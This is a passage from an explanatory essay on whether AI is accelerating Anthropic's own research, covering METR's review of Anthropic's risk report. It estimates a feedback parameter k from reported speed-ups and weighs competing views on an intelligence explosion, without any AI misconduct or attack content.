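METR also reviewed the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

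The estimate of a twofold acceleration depends heavily on the method of analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure may help explain why the public index has not sped up, because a company that is catching up with its rivals, or overtaking them, can accelerate without the best score in the field rising any faster.

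The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on real research. The comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

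Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

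### From a speed-up to k

In the formula for a subcritical pile, the speed-up is 1 + k after one round, 1 + k + k² after two, and approaches 1/(1 − k) after many, so a twofold speed-up does not mean that k is 2.

Calculating k from a speed-up requires knowing how many rounds have taken place. The table gives k for the AECI estimate of 1.9, the top of its confidence interval and the lower figure of 1.4. These values assume that all the speed-up comes from feedback that began in October 2025, and that k has not changed since.

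| Rounds completed | k for a speed-up of 1.4 | k for a speed-up of 1.9 | k for a speed-up of 2.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Many | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

If an improvement at Anthropic starts helping with the next one within weeks, the loop has already run many times and k is probably about 0.5, close to the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If an improvement takes most of a year to start helping, the same speed-up implies a k near 0.9, and values well above 1 are possible.

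The assumptions could make the estimate of k too high or too low. Counting only 80 per cent of the extra speed as AI's contribution lowers the long-run figure for 1.9 from 0.47 to 0.42. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, which would make the true k higher. k has also probably been rising, so its current value is probably above the average.

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is also well below criticality on this model. A speed-up that settles at 2 means a k of 0.5, so a company could pass the threshold with a loop half as strong as one that sustains itself.

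### Two readings of the evidence

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If he is measuring the loop's strength by k, his estimate puts k between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.25 in the long run.

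noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog that published Naam's essay, summarises his reasons. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in capability should buy a smaller speed-up than the last, and faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

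METR's assessment, published two months later, weakens the last of these reasons. Its central estimate is well above the speed-up that a k of 0.2 would produce, even after allowing for causes other than AI. But the low end of METR's range, 1.1, would still fit Naam's account. Diminishing returns alone don't settle the question, because estimates of r for AI software fall both above and below 1. Naam acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

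Naam also disputes the common assumption that doubling the number of AI researchers roughly doubles the work done. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that running more agents in parallel helps get through many problems quickly but helps much less with hard ones. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems often shrank very fast as agents were added, and sometimes seemed to stop. He wanted more data, and his figures for a billion agents extrapolate far beyond any experiment.

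Anthropic's numbers fit this pattern. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August, Mint reports, yet the estimated speed-up was only about twofold. This evidence is imperfect because the agents shared a limited supply of computing power and many may have been doing small jobs.

Others read the same evidence as a sign that an explosion is close. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though Infobae notes that METR had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this conclusion.

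Cotra's calculation depends on the acceleration compounding, which is the point in dispute. One doubling of speed over a year doesn't settle it, because a loop with k above 1 would produce that in its early rounds and so would a subcritical loop on the way to a steady level. Her view gets more support from the fact that the doubling was unexpected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If feedback has grown faster than informed people expected, it may continue to do so.

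The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went quickly from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems. He thinks both fields reward great persistence in working through easy opportunities. The comparison is weakest where AI research depends on large experiments. A computer can check a formal proof almost at once, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips.

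### What would reveal k

A laboratory could measure the feedback by changing only the AI that its researchers use. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the last one. Two similar teams then do the same research with the same amount of time and computing power, one using the new model and the other using the old. If the first team's work would raise the next model's score by 14 points and the second team's by 9, the 10-point improvement has caused 5 further points, so the feedback is 0.5 per round.

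This figure would be too high as an estimate of k, because both teams start after the new model's developers have used up the easiest improvements. The laboratory would also have to record how much more research each point takes than it did a generation earlier, and repeat the comparison with several models to see whether k is rising or falling. A k of 0.5 would mean something very different if it had been 0.3 one model earlier than if it had been 0.7. Graphs of benchmark scores cannot replace these comparisons, because Burtsev's model implies that k could pass 1 without any visible break in progress.

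Ord wants companies to report the length of a generation, which must be measured separately. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. The gaps of a month or two between them do not give the length of a generation, because work on several models can overlap and a generation may last longer than the gap between models. Anthropic would have to trace when researchers began using each model, when the resulting ideas passed their tests, and which later training run first included them.
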